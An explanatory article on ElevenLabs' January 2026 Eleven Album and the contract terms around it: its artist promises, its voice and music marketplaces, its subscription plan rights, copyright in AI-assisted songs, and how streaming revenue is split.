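# The artist terms behind ElevenLabs' Eleven Album and Iconic Marketplace

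## What ElevenLabs announced in January 2026

The Eleven Album is a compilation of songs that ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, released on 21 January 2026. Its 13 credited contributors, including Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel, made their tracks with Eleven Music, a model that generates songs from written prompts. ElevenLabs used the release to promote the model. In the same announcement, it advertised other ways for artists to earn money from AI, such as licensing their voices to brands and studios or licensing their songs for AI training. Each offer involves a different contract, often with a different party, but ElevenLabs presented them as one package.

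### The company

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. The company became known for software that reads text aloud in a convincing voice and for voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's voice. When it moved into music in August 2025, Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* described it as best known for voiceovers and voice agents, the automated systems that handle a company's customer calls.

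ElevenLabs' valuation doubled from $11 billion in February 2026 to $22 billion in September. Investors set the February figure in a $500 million funding round a few weeks after the album came out, as described in Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs's $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno's*. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the September figure after investors bought $300 million of shares from its employees. Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report from late November that also put annual recurring revenue (roughly, what current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year) at $700 million. That is twice the $350 million reported for the end of 2025, though the newer figure comes from one unnamed person.

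Music seems to account for little of ElevenLabs' growth. The company credits a good part of that growth to voice agents, and business customers now supply 55% of its revenue. It could therefore afford to pay artists well or to run its music projects as publicity, and an artist can't tell from the valuation which it is doing.

### Who made the album

In its press release ElevenLabs (2026) named 13 contributors. They sort roughly as follows:

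- Veteran performers: Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel, and Michael Feinstein, a singer and pianist who specialises in older American standards.
- Producers and songwriters: Patrick Patrikios, who has written and produced for Britney Spears; the Bay Area rapper and producer IAMSU!; the film and television composer Demitri Leiros; the Nashville songwriter Emily Falvey; the indie-pop songwriter Sunsetto; and KondZilla, a Brazilian funk and urban music brand with about 40 billion YouTube views.
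- AI-native acts: Kai and angelbaby, whom ElevenLabs presents as virtual characters, and King Willonius, the comedian and musician behind the viral AI song "BBL Drizzy".
- An investor: Chris Lyons, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who also produces music.

One of the 13 endorsements came from Lyons, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, profits if ElevenLabs does well. The firm already owned part of ElevenLabs when the album appeared, and it increased its stake the following month. ElevenLabs gave Lyons's job title in the January announcement but did not mention the firm's stake.

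The audience figures also deserve caution. According to the release, the participating artists together represent over 5 billion streams, but in the same release Staniszewski, the chief executive, put the total at over 1 billion. ElevenLabs' album page, *Meet the Eleven Album*, credits Patrikios alone with more than 5 billion. Whichever number is right, it describes the artists' past careers and doesn't measure how many people played the new songs.

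The Eleven Album is an album only in a loose sense. Creative Collaboration's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the 'Eleven Album'* (2026) reported that many of the songs were on a public Spotify playlist and others, including Minnelli's, were on the ElevenLabs website. That fits with ElevenLabs' statement that the artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels.

"Made with Eleven Music" is an even looser description. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album* repeated Billboard's account that AI generated some songs entirely, sometimes with soundalikes of famous people who had agreed to it, while on other tracks human songwriters added their own ideas and voices to an AI backing. Falvey took the second approach, generating a tropical house track and writing a song over it.

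The album page now lists 20 names instead of 13. In late April 2026, ElevenLabs released an eight-track second volume by seven other acts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. It added those acts to the same page, and the January compilation is now Vol. 1.

### Products with similar names

ElevenLabs has given several quite different services names that are easy to mix up.

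| Name | Launched | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven Music | August 2025 | The AI model that generates songs from written prompts |
| Iconic Marketplace | November 2025 | A catalogue of famous voices, where companies ask rights holders for permission to use an AI version |
| Music Marketplace | March 2026 (terms last updated 28 February) | A service where users sell licences to songs they generated |
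| ElevenMusic | April 2026 | An app, and then a streaming and remix platform, built on Eleven Music |

The two marketplaces are the easiest to confuse. The Iconic Marketplace sells the use of celebrity voices, such as Michael Caine's for an advertisement, while the Music Marketplace sells finished songs that other subscribers generated. The older Voice Library lets ordinary users share clones of their own voices and earn money when paying subscribers use them. The more than $11 million that ElevenLabs cites in payments to creators went to people in the Voice Library, not to musicians or the celebrities on the Iconic Marketplace. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* uses both "Voice Library" and "Voice Marketplace" for the same thing.

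Other sources also made mistakes. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* called the Iconic Marketplace the "Iconic Voice Marketplace". In September 2026, Music Business Worldwide dated ElevenMusic to August 2025, when the underlying model came out. The app reached Apple's store on 1 April 2026, according to the same outlet's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile*. ElevenLabs itself called Eleven Music "newly unveiled" in January 2026, more than five months after launching it.

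The Music Marketplace had not launched in January 2026, so the press release contains no offer to sell generated tracks there. The Iconic Marketplace had opened in November 2025 with more than 25 voices, and ElevenLabs named two of the album's stars, Minnelli and Garfunkel, among them. The press release nevertheless said that several participating artists "will also join" that marketplace. *Introducing The Eleven Album*, ElevenLabs' companion post, said more accurately that several "are on" it. The current catalogue, on ElevenLabs' page *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, includes Garfunkel and Feinstein but not Minnelli.

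### The rights in one song

Minnelli's contribution illustrates the legal terms well because it involves several separate rights. We the Italians' *ElevenLabs enters music with Liza Minnelli and AI-driven creativity* identified it as an electronic dance track called "Kids Wait Till You Hear This". According to a summary in Particle.news' *ElevenLabs Releases AI-Assisted 'Eleven Album' With Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel*, Minnelli has said that the vocals are her own and that AI supplied the musical arrangement, despite the headline about "an AI Liza Minnelli".

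The *master recording* is this particular recording of the song, and the *composition* is the song's melody and words. They are separate property and often have different owners. A record label or the artist typically owns the master, while a music publisher manages the composition. A film producer who wants to use Minnelli's track in a scene needs permission for both. A singer who wants to record a new version needs permission only for the composition, because the new version is a new master.

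A music generator produces a sound recording and the composition embodied in it together. In ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), "Output", the contract's term for what a user generates, covers both. If a person sings new words over a generated backing, both the recording and the song are therefore part Output and part that person's own work.

Neither of those rights covers Minnelli's voice itself. If a cruise line wanted an advertisement read in her voice, with no music from the track, the owners of the master and the composition would have no say, but Minnelli would, through the *right of publicity*. In many US states, this legal right lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness and often voice.

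This right matters more now that companies can use a *voice clone*, an AI model that produces speech or singing resembling one person. The cruise line no longer needs Minnelli to record in a studio, but it still needs her permission, which she can sell. For a dead performer, the estate or company that holds the rights sells that permission. In its marketing, ElevenLabs warns customers that unlicensed celebrity voice tools create legal risk under right of publicity laws.

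The remaining term, *opt-in*, concerns AI companies' use of existing works and voices. If a company wanted to train a future music model on "Kids Wait Till You Hear This", an opt-in arrangement would keep the song out of the training data until its rights holders chose to include it, while an opt-out arrangement would include it unless they objected. The master and the composition can have different owners, and one owner's consent does not cover the other's rights. The rights holder is also not always the artist. If a songwriter has signed rights over to a publisher, the publisher may have the power to consent.

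### Four arrangements in one announcement

In its January release, ElevenLabs described the album, the voice marketplace and its deals with the music industry, with the common theme that artists keep control. An artist can take part in one of these without the others. Garfunkel has contributed a track and licensed a voice. Patrikios contributed a track and was later among the first to share music on the Music Marketplace. A songwriter whose publisher licenses songs for training might never use the generator.

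Each contributor to the album made an arrangement with ElevenLabs. The company describes the contributors as a curated group, so artists could not simply sign up. ElevenLabs made public promises about ownership and streaming income, but neither of its January announcements includes the text of a contract or mentions whether contributors received a fee. According to the company, streaming income reaches each artist through the artist's own channels, not through ElevenLabs.

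Users of Eleven Music enter into a contract with ElevenLabs on its standard terms, which they accept by using the service, unless they have a signed written agreement. Their subscription plan determines what they may do with the Output.

Selling a generated track brings in a second set of terms, ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026). The seller and buyer are both ElevenLabs users, and each agrees to the company's terms instead of negotiating with the other. The seller authorises ElevenLabs to offer the track and set its price, and ElevenLabs grants the buyer a licence.

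To license a voice on the Iconic Marketplace, a company makes an agreement with the rights holder rather than with ElevenLabs. The rights holder may be a living performer, an estate or the owner of a fictional character. ElevenLabs introduces the two parties and may then help produce the audio. The Decoder reported that ElevenLabs "handles licensing agreements", which sounds like a larger role, but on its current marketplace page ElevenLabs describes a licence between the other two parties. The rights holder presumably also has an agreement that lets ElevenLabs build and list the voice, but the marketplace page does not give its terms.

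An artist or manager licensing out a famous voice on one marketplace can refuse a particular advertiser and negotiate the fee, territory and length of use, but has to accept the price ElevenLabs sets when selling a generated song on the other.

**Licensing songs for training** is mostly negotiated by companies that represent artists or their labels. ElevenLabs made its deals with Kobalt, a publisher that represents songwriters, and with Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels and distributors. In September 2026 it added a licensing agreement with Universal Music Group, its first with a major label (ElevenLabs, 2026). A Kobalt songwriter has a contract with Kobalt, and a band on a Merlin label has one with the label, which belongs to Merlin. Neither has to sign anything with ElevenLabs for such a deal to exist, so their own publishing or recording contract is the first place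 to look for what they agreed to or are owed.

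## What the album's contributors were promised

ElevenLabs made its promises to the album's contributors in two sentences of the January press release. The first described artists using AI "while maintaining full authorship and commercial rights". The second said that the artists retain full ownership of their work and released the tracks through their own streaming channels, so all the streaming revenue goes back to them. An outsider who hasn't seen the contracts can still work out what they would need to contain for each promise to hold, and where a contract could satisfy the promise and still be a poor deal for the artist.

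### The promises as contract terms

Full ownership would mean that ElevenLabs has no claim to the master recording or the composition, but it wouldn't limit what the owner licenses back. The press release would still be accurate if a contributor owned a track and had given ElevenLabs a permanent right to play it in advertisements. ElevenLabs must have some permission, because it streams the songs on its own website. Its permission must be wider for April's second volume, because it intended users to remix those eight tracks. In a statement that Music Business Worldwide carried, the volume's executive producer, Roahn Hylton, described the platform as designed to keep ownership with artists and writers, which is compatible with ElevenLabs having that wider permission.

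It's also unclear who some of the owners are. Feinstein said he created his track with his music partner, Bobby Day, who is not among the 13 credited names and may own a share. KondZilla is a brand, and its entry on the album page describes a "Partner Director at KondZilla". Kai and angelbaby are virtual characters and can't own anything, so the owners are presumably the people behind them, whom ElevenLabs doesn't name.

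The promise of full authorship is stranger, because ElevenLabs can't make anyone the author of a song under copyright law. That depends on who created what. ElevenLabs could, however, agree to credit the contributor as writer and producer, and never to seek a credit for itself or its model.

With full commercial rights, a contributor could sell the track, license it to a film or put it in an advertisement without asking ElevenLabs. Ordinary users of Eleven Music face limits on such uses, which vary by subscription plan. The contributors' contracts would have to lift those limits for "full" to be accurate.

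An artist who releases a track through their own channels normally delivers it to their profile on each streaming service, either themselves or through a label or distributor. The artist, or the company acting for them, then receives the payments and listening data and can take the track down.

The revenue promise is the easiest to believe because, if the money goes from the streaming service to the artist's side, ElevenLabs never handles it and the artist has nothing to audit. *ElevenLabs Just Dropped An AI Music Album Featuring Grammy Legends* (Meek, 2026) and *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator* (Weatherbed) both gave the artists' share as 100%, attributing the claim to ElevenLabs. That can only mean 100% of what the streaming service pays out, and a distributor, label, publisher or co-writer may have a claim on that money before the artist does. ElevenLabs left the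 revenue promise out of its companion blog post.

### Own channels or a Spotify exclusive?

Consequence reported that ElevenLabs had signed an exclusive partnership with Spotify to release the album. That is hard to reconcile with the artists using their own channels, which would ordinarily include services such as Apple Music and YouTube. NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who collaborated* also described the company, not the artists, as releasing the album on Spotify.

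The album was not strictly exclusive to Spotify, because ElevenLabs streamed it on its own site from the first day. The Spotify version was a public playlist, which anyone can build from tracks on different artists' profiles, and this favours ElevenLabs' account. Perhaps Spotify had the only authorised playlist while each artist could release the song anywhere. This is a guess, as ElevenLabs mentions no exclusive deal in either of its announcements. Under a real exclusive, the artist would lose any income other services would have paid while it lasted.

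Minnelli's track fits the promise least well. It was missing from the playlist at first, so on launch day listeners heard the album's biggest name on the company's channel. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it pays anything for plays on its own site. A spokesperson said all the songs would reach Spotify soon, according to the Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reposted.

### The terms ElevenLabs did not publish

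An artist who received an invitation to a third volume would want to know at least the following, none of which is public:

- Whether contributors received an upfront fee, and how much.
- How ElevenLabs may use the tracks, names and faces in its marketing. It used all three in January, so the contributors presumably agreed to something. Nobody outside knows whether they can veto a particular advertisement.
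- Whether there is any exclusivity. Could a contributor make a promotional track for a rival music generator a month later?
- How long the permissions last, and whether an artist who regrets taking part can have the song removed from the ElevenLabs site.
- Whether ElevenLabs may train models on the recordings or voices, including vocal takes that never came out.

Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs' partnerships team told NBC News that the music model is "fully trained on licensed music". This doesn't rule out training on the contributors' work, because their contracts could themselves license it for that use.

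None of the articles by Meek, Weatherbed or NBC News reports a payment to a contributor. The closest evidence is a comment from Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and outspoken critic of generative AI, who told Mashable that nobody legitimate in the business partners with these technology companies for free. Bateman thought the companies pay "a lot of money" for what amounts to marketing. She was inferring this from how the industry usually works, and didn't claim to have seen a contract or to know what anyone on the album earned.

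The inference is reasonable, but there are other explanations. Minnelli had a reason to take part without a fee, because her song shares its title with her memoir and she called it a tease for the book. Lyons works for a firm that owns part of ElevenLabs. Minnelli had also dealt with the company before, when she represented the estate of her mother, Judy Garland, as it licensed Garland's voice for ElevenLabs' reading app. Domus' *Eleven Labs AI raises famous voices from the dead* (2024) called that licence "presumably well-paid", which is also a guess.

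### Who did what on the tracks

Public accounts of the work cover only some of the songs, and most come from the artists or from ElevenLabs.

| Contributor | Reported human part | Reported AI part | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnelli | Vocal ad-libs | Dance arrangement | Who directed and edited the arrangement |
| Garfunkel | Words from a memoir | Piano backing | Whether the voice is a live reading |
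| Falvey | A song written over the backing | Tropical house track | How much Falvey changed the backing |
| Feinstein | Creative choices, with Bobby Day | Not specified | Who wrote, played and sang what |
| KondZilla | Experiments with Brazilian funk elements | Not specified | Who wrote the English trap/R&B song |

Minnelli gave the clearest account, in response to people who had assumed the vocals were not hers. In a Facebook post on the day of release, she said the vocals were her own and named what she would not allow ElevenLabs to do: "Create, clone or copy my voice!" Coleman's *Liza Minnelli defends AI use on first new song in 13 years* (2026) quotes the post at length. Her representative confirmed that the voice is hers, according to eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026).

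Minnelli's post is also the closest thing to a disclosed contract term, assuming her contract matches it. The post is awkward for ElevenLabs, which had named her among the voices on the Iconic Marketplace two months earlier. A marketplace for AI versions of voices can offer little from someone who forbids cloning. She may have changed her mind, or ElevenLabs may have announced more than she had agreed to. Neither has publicly explained the discrepancy.

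Garfunkel's track, "Authorship", is a spoken-word piece with gentle piano and the sound of rain. According to The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song*, the words are excerpts from Garfunkel's memoir, *What Is It All But Luminous*, and the piano is AI-generated. Garfunkel has licensed an AI clone of his voice through the Iconic Marketplace, so the reading could be either a studio performance or the clone. Garfunkel described the track as "My voice plus the technology", which fits both.

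Consequence didn't say which songs Billboard meant when it described some as entirely AI-generated, or which famous people had agreed to soundalikes. The fully generated songs are probably by the virtual acts, but that is speculation. ElevenLabs said each contributor "produced a fully original track", which could describe someone who wrote and sang over a backing track or someone who typed a prompt and picked the best result.

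### Why the human share affects ownership

If ElevenLabs promises in its contract with Falvey not to claim the song, Falvey can enforce that promise. The contract doesn't bind anyone else, so Falvey would need copyright to stop others from copying the song, and US copyright protects only human authorship.

The U.S. Copyright Office explained how it applies this rule to AI in a January 2025 report. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), generated material qualifies only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. That can happen when a person's own work remains perceptible in the result, or when a person creatively arranges the generated material. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report's central finding that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to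 make the user an author.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a generated picture of a cat that the Office used to illustrate its reasoning. The picture contained what the prompt had asked for, but also a breed, pose, facial expression and stray human hand that nobody had specified. The software determined how the user's idea looked, and trying again with new prompts didn't change the Office's view. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for a bright tropical house track with steel drums has left the melody, chords and bass line to the model.

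Two court cases bear on this:

- *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concerned an image whose owner, Stephen Thaler, named a machine as its only author. Thaler lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* argues that this essentially applies the rule nationwide. Strictly, the refusal only leaves the appeal court's decision standing. Nor did the case settle how much human input is enough, since Thaler hadn't claimed any.
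- *Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to what musicians do. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the generator Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused registration three times. Allen sued. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling from the federal court in Colorado in the second or third quarter of 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending on 28 May. Anyone relying on the Office's position on prompts should check whether the court has ruled since.

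Falvey's track is fairly well protected under the current rule. The words and melody Falvey wrote over the backing are ordinary human authorship, as is the vocal performance if Falvey or another person sang it. The generated backing is probably unprotected unless Falvey reworked it substantially. The Copyright Office told Allen that he could have registered only the edits he made after generating the image and disclaimed the rest, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. Falvey could presumably do the same with the song. A producer who took the chorus would then infringe the copyright, but taking only the backing probably wouldn't infringe it.

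Minnelli's position is weaker, even though she is much more famous and her voice is real. According to eWeek, she repeats the title and the phrase "All eyes on you", and ends with "All eyes on me". US copyright doesn't protect titles and short phrases, so if the model composed all the music, the composition may contain almost nothing that anyone owns. The master recording has stronger protection because it captures a human performance. Anyone who sampled her ad-libs would need permission from the recording's owner, but someone who rebuilt the beat and had another singer shout the same words might not need permission. If that singer imitated Minnelli, though, she could have a right of publicity claim.

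ElevenLabs promised both artists "full ownership" and may well have kept that promise, but it can only give up rights that exist. This would matter if a film company wanted to license one of the songs, because a buyer usually asks the seller to guarantee that nobody else can use the music for free. Falvey could guarantee that for the words and melody, while Minnelli might be able to guarantee it only for her performance.

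An artist in this position would benefit from keeping dated lyric drafts, vocal takes and editing files from before and after each generation, to show which parts a person made. Eleven Music lets users adjust lyrics, timing and instrumentation, and download up to six *stems*, the separate layers of a track such as drums or vocals. A contributor who cut up and rearranged those stems would have a better claim to the result than one who released the first version.

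### What all the revenue from a million streams is worth

Spotify divides a share of its revenue among rights holders instead of paying a fixed rate per stream, so the amount varies with the listener's country and subscription. In this example, a million streams account for $5,000 of a service's revenue, which is a round number for simple arithmetic, not a published rate. The distributor takes 15% of the recording income, although some distributors charge a flat annual fee instead.

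The split comes from Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup*, which reports data for 2020 to 2024. Streaming services kept around 30% of the proceeds, labels received 42%, publishers 5%, songwriters 10% and performers 13%. The first column below applies those averages to an artist with a label and a publisher, and the second to an independent artist who owns both the master and the composition. In both cases, the artist is the only performer and writer.

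| Share of $5,000 | Artist with a label and publisher | Independent artist |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming service | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Label | $2,100 | none |
| Publisher | $250 | none |
| Distributor | none | $412 |
| Artist | $1,150 | $3,088 |

The independent artist's figure is the $2,750 the recording earns, minus the distributor's 15%, plus the $750 the song earns. If a million streams brought in twice as much revenue, every figure would double.

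On these assumptions, an artist who owns everything earns about $1,900 more per million streams than one with the average label arrangement. That gain doesn't come from ElevenLabs, since an independent artist who records a song without AI and releases it through the same distributor gets the same $3,088. ElevenLabs has promised not to take a cut, which preserves the artist's income but doesn't add to it. And $3,088 isn't much of a reason for someone like Minnelli or Garfunkel to take part, so the missing information about fees matters more than the revenue promise.

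How much of a track humans made can also affect this income. The $750 for the song goes to its writers and publishers, and a wholly generated composition may have no writer entitled to collect it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* lists as an open question how to divide royalties from AI-assisted music among creators, labels, publishers, platforms and users.

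Streaming services differ in what they pay for AI-generated recordings. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper on Spotify, says AI-generated tracks can earn the same streaming revenue as human ones. Tidal, a smaller service, set 15 July as the date it would stop paying royalties on "wholly AI-generated" music. In 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*, the company defined this as a song where every component came from generative AI. Minnelli's vocals and Falvey's writing should keep their tracks outside that definition. The songs that Billboard described as entirely generated would meet it, so "all streaming revenue" from Tidal would be nothing for those songs. Tidal uses detection tools to identify such tracks, so a song with a human vocal over a generated backing could also lose royalties if the software misclassified it.

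## Releasing and selling a track made with Eleven Music

ElevenLabs' standard terms apply to ordinary artists who make a track with Eleven Music, but the album's contributors may have had separate contracts. Ordinary artists can release a song on Spotify and similar services, sell licences to it on the Music Marketplace, or publish it on ElevenLabs' own ElevenMusic app. ElevenLabs has published detailed terms for streaming releases and the Marketplace, but very little about what it pays artists on the app.

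### What each subscription plan allows

When the album came out, users' rights depended on ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* of 25 November 2025. The *Music Terms* of 9 October 2026, which were still on its site in early December, allow much more commercial use but mostly fewer minutes. In the table, an arrow marks a change between the two versions, and a single entry means the rule stayed the same.

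| Plan | Streaming services | Advertising | Film and TV | Credit to ElevenLabs | Minutes generated a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No → yes | No | Required | 11 |
| Starter | No | No → yes | No | Required → not required | 30 → 17 |
| Creator | Yes | No → yes | No | Required → not required | 250 → 62 |
| Pro | Yes | No → yes | No | Required → not required | 500 → 304 |
| Scale | Yes | Online only → yes | No | Required → not required | 1,500 → 1,100 |
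| Business | Yes | Online only → yes | No | Required → not required | 4,000 → 4,800 |

The October "yes" for advertising excludes TV and radio, which presumably rules out commercials there. Using a song in a film or TV programme requires an Enterprise plan, whose price ElevenLabs gives only on request. ElevenLabs now has two Enterprise plans, and the cheaper-sounding one, Enterprise Music Lite, doesn't cover film or TV.

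The plans up to Pro are for individuals only. A small label with staff would need Scale, which is open to organisations with fewer than 10 employees, or Business, for those with fewer than 50.

A Starter subscriber can now put a song in a paid online advertisement but can't release it on Spotify. The October table permits most commercial use on the Free plan, but ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which carry the same date, restrict free users to non-commercial purposes. Service-specific terms override the general ones where they conflict, so the permission probably stands. It is of little use, though, because free users can't download their songs.

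The Creator plan lost three quarters of its generation minutes. At three minutes a song, a subscriber now gets about 20 attempts a month, down from about 83. Someone who generates ten versions before choosing one can finish two songs a month instead of eight. The download allowance is still 250 minutes, far more than the subscriber can generate.

ElevenLabs had already changed these rules once before the album. Under its terms of 14 August 2025, ElevenLabs (2025) let Starter subscribers release songs on streaming services and let all paying individuals use them in online advertisements. Enterprise customers, however, couldn't release songs on Spotify. Three months later, ElevenLabs removed streaming rights from Starter and advertising rights from Creator and Pro, but it had restored the advertising rights by October 2026. An artist planning a year ahead can't assume that the current permissions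 will last. ElevenLabs now promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially reduce users' rights, unless they are made for legal, safety or security reasons.

### One song on Spotify, a podcast and an advertisement

Suppose a songwriter on the Creator plan generates a backing track and writes a song over it. They want to release the song on Spotify, play it in a podcast and license it to a coffee company for an advertisement.

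The November 2025 terms allowed only the Spotify release on that plan. They also required a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs" wherever the song appeared, at least as prominent as the text around it. Artists have little control over the text beside a song title on Spotify, so it isn't obvious where this credit would have gone.

For the podcast, the songwriter would have needed Pro if the show had no sponsors, or Scale if it was sponsored. Scale covered use in a single show, but not as theme music.

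The advertisement was harder to license. Scale and Business covered online advertising, so the songwriter could have used either plan to advertise their own concerts. But ElevenLabs excluded "corporate client use" from both, and supplying a song to a coffee company probably counts as that. The songwriter might have had to negotiate an Enterprise agreement for one advertisement.

Under the October 2026 terms, the Creator plan covers all three uses and no longer requires the credit. The coffee company could also play the advertisement in its shops, because the plan now includes offline commercial use. But if the company later wanted to run the advertisement on television, the songwriter would need the full Enterprise Music plan. A Creator subscriber who agrees to the deal should limit it in writing to the uses the plan covers.

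ElevenLabs also makes users responsible for following the rules of each streaming service, such as Spotify, on labelling AI-generated content. It warns that any marking it adds to the audio doesn't fulfil the user's own legal duty to disclose.

Professional releases usually use lossless WAV files, which are available on the Pro plan and above but not on Creator. The songwriter also needs a distributor that accepts AI-assisted music. In April 2026 the music company Believe announced that it and TuneCore, a distributor many independent artists use, would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms. Music Business Worldwide reported that Believe signed a licensing agreement with ElevenLabs at the same time, so tracks from Eleven Music should be accepted.

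### What happens when a user changes plan

In both versions, upgrading gives every song already in the account the rights of the better plan. A songwriter could therefore experiment on the Free plan and subscribe to Creator only after making something worth releasing. Cancelling a subscription doesn't normally force an artist to withdraw a release, because a song keeps the rights of the plan the artist made it on.

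Upgrading and then cancelling is riskier. Suppose the songwriter makes a song on the Free plan, upgrades to Creator to release it on Spotify, and cancels a few months later. In November 2025, ElevenLabs said it would treat upgraded songs as if the user had made them on the higher plan, so the release could have stayed up. The October 2026 terms lack that explanation. After a downgrade, a song is now subject to the plan in effect "when that Output was created", here the Free plan. Read literally, this would make the Spotify release a breach of contract.

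ElevenLabs may not have intended that result, but a songwriter can avoid the problem by generating the final version after upgrading.

It's also unclear whether the October permissions cover a song from January 2026. ElevenLabs updates its music terms "prospectively", which could mean that the new rules apply to any future use or only to new songs. Anyone who wants to put an older track in an advertisement should ask the company in writing.

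### Ownership, prompts and clearance

Under the *Music Terms*, users keep all rights in their Output "as between you and ElevenLabs", so ElevenLabs won't claim the song. But as with the album, ElevenLabs can't give them copyright in parts that no human wrote.

The user gives ElevenLabs a broad licence in return. Section 4(a) of the *Terms of Service* defines "Content" as everything a user puts in, such as lyrics or recordings, and everything the models return. Under section 4(d), ElevenLabs may copy, adapt, distribute and publicly perform that Content to provide and improve its services and to develop new products. The licence is permanent, worldwide and royalty-free, and the company can pass it on to others. If ElevenLabs built the songwriter's track into a new product, it wouldn't owe the songwriter anything under this clause.

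The licence to ElevenLabs is non-exclusive, so the songwriter can still license the song to others. But they couldn't sell a coffee company fully exclusive use, because ElevenLabs already has permission to use the song. The songwriter would have to tell the company about that exception.

Section 4(d) also covers a user's voice. A singer who uploads a demo allows ElevenLabs to reproduce their voice and create derivative works from it to provide and improve its services. The company promises not to commercialise the voice "on a standalone basis" without permission, which is much weaker than Minnelli's public ban on cloning. Users can opt out of training on their Content through the "Data use" menu in their account settings, but the rest of the licence still applies. Opting out also doesn't undo past training, so a singer should do it before uploading anything.

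For users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, the licence over Output lasts for "the duration set out in these Terms" instead of being perpetual. This limit is in section 4(e) of ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), which were still on the site in February 2026.

The rules on prompts are strict for professional musicians. Users may not enter the real or stage name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead. The clause makes no exception for the user's own name, so Art Garfunkel would break the standard terms by naming himself in a request for a piano part that suits him. Users also may not enter a distinctive portion of any song's lyrics if a reasonable person would think they meant to refer to that song. A songwriter who pasted in the chorus of their own hit to try it as a dance track would seem to break this rule.

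ElevenLabs also prohibits "any song title", with no qualification. Nobody could follow this rule literally, since "Hello" and "Yesterday" are song titles. ElevenLabs presumably wants to stop people from requesting imitations of particular songs, but an artist with a real reason to refer to their own work would still be safer with written permission.

The *Music Terms* make the user responsible for reviewing Output for clearance before publishing it, which means checking that a song doesn't infringe anyone else's rights. The user also guarantees that neither the material they enter nor their use of the Output will violate anyone's rights. Yet ElevenLabs has said that songs from its generator "are cleared for commercial use", according to Music Business Worldwide.

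Both statements can be true if "cleared" means that ElevenLabs licensed its training material and allows commercial use. It doesn't mean the company has checked the new melody against existing songs. An individual songwriter can't realistically check them all, but is still the one who made the guarantee if the chorus resembles someone else's. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* made a similar criticism in March, adding that ElevenLabs didn't promise exclusivity, so another user could generate an identical or very similar track.

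Users also may not put Output into a collection that other people can license or download for use in their own content, even for free, unless ElevenLabs agrees in writing. This rules out the stock-music libraries where composers of background music often sell their work. In August 2025 users could still contribute to libraries of up to 100 generated tracks. By November ElevenLabs had banned such libraries on all standard plans, and it then opened its own.

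### Selling a song on the Music Marketplace

A seller on the Music Marketplace accepts the *Music Marketplace Addendum* of 28 February 2026. That was still the version online in April, and no later one has been found. The October *Terms of Service* incorporate the Addendum without giving its date, so a seller should check for a newer version before publishing.

According to ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?*, a seller can upload five tracks a day and offer one variation of each. By publishing a track, the seller authorises ElevenLabs to host, market, distribute and sublicense it, and to set the conditions on which others may use it. The Addendum also refers to the licence in section 4(d), which in the European terms covers only users' inputs. This looks like a drafting error, and it probably changes little because the seller gives a separate authorisation in the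 Addendum.

ElevenLabs then sets the price "at our discretion". It also decides the seller's share, based on factors such as the buyer's subscription tier and the song's price in credits, the units customers spend on ElevenLabs services. A seller could presumably earn different amounts from two buyers of the same song if one had paid less for each credit.

ElevenLabs' help pages are more specific. The seller's share starts at 25% of the purchase price, before any fees and taxes, and the company says it will rise for active users. It doesn't say how active a seller has to be or how high the share can go. On a hypothetical $20 licence, the seller would get $5. An independent artist earning $3,088 per million Spotify streams would need about 1,600 streams to make the same amount.

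The 25% share isn't in the Addendum, which says only that a seller "may be eligible" for a reward. ElevenLabs reserves the right to adjust the factors behind the reward as it sees fit, so it could lower the share without renegotiating with the seller.

To collect the money, the seller opens an account with Stripe, a payments company, and accepts its terms. In its guidance on voice payouts, ElevenLabs warns that it may have to withhold 30% of what a non-US recipient earns from US customers if the recipient hasn't completed the right tax form. The Marketplace uses the same payout system, so this probably applies to music too. If so, a seller who forgot the form could lose $1.50 on the $5 sale.

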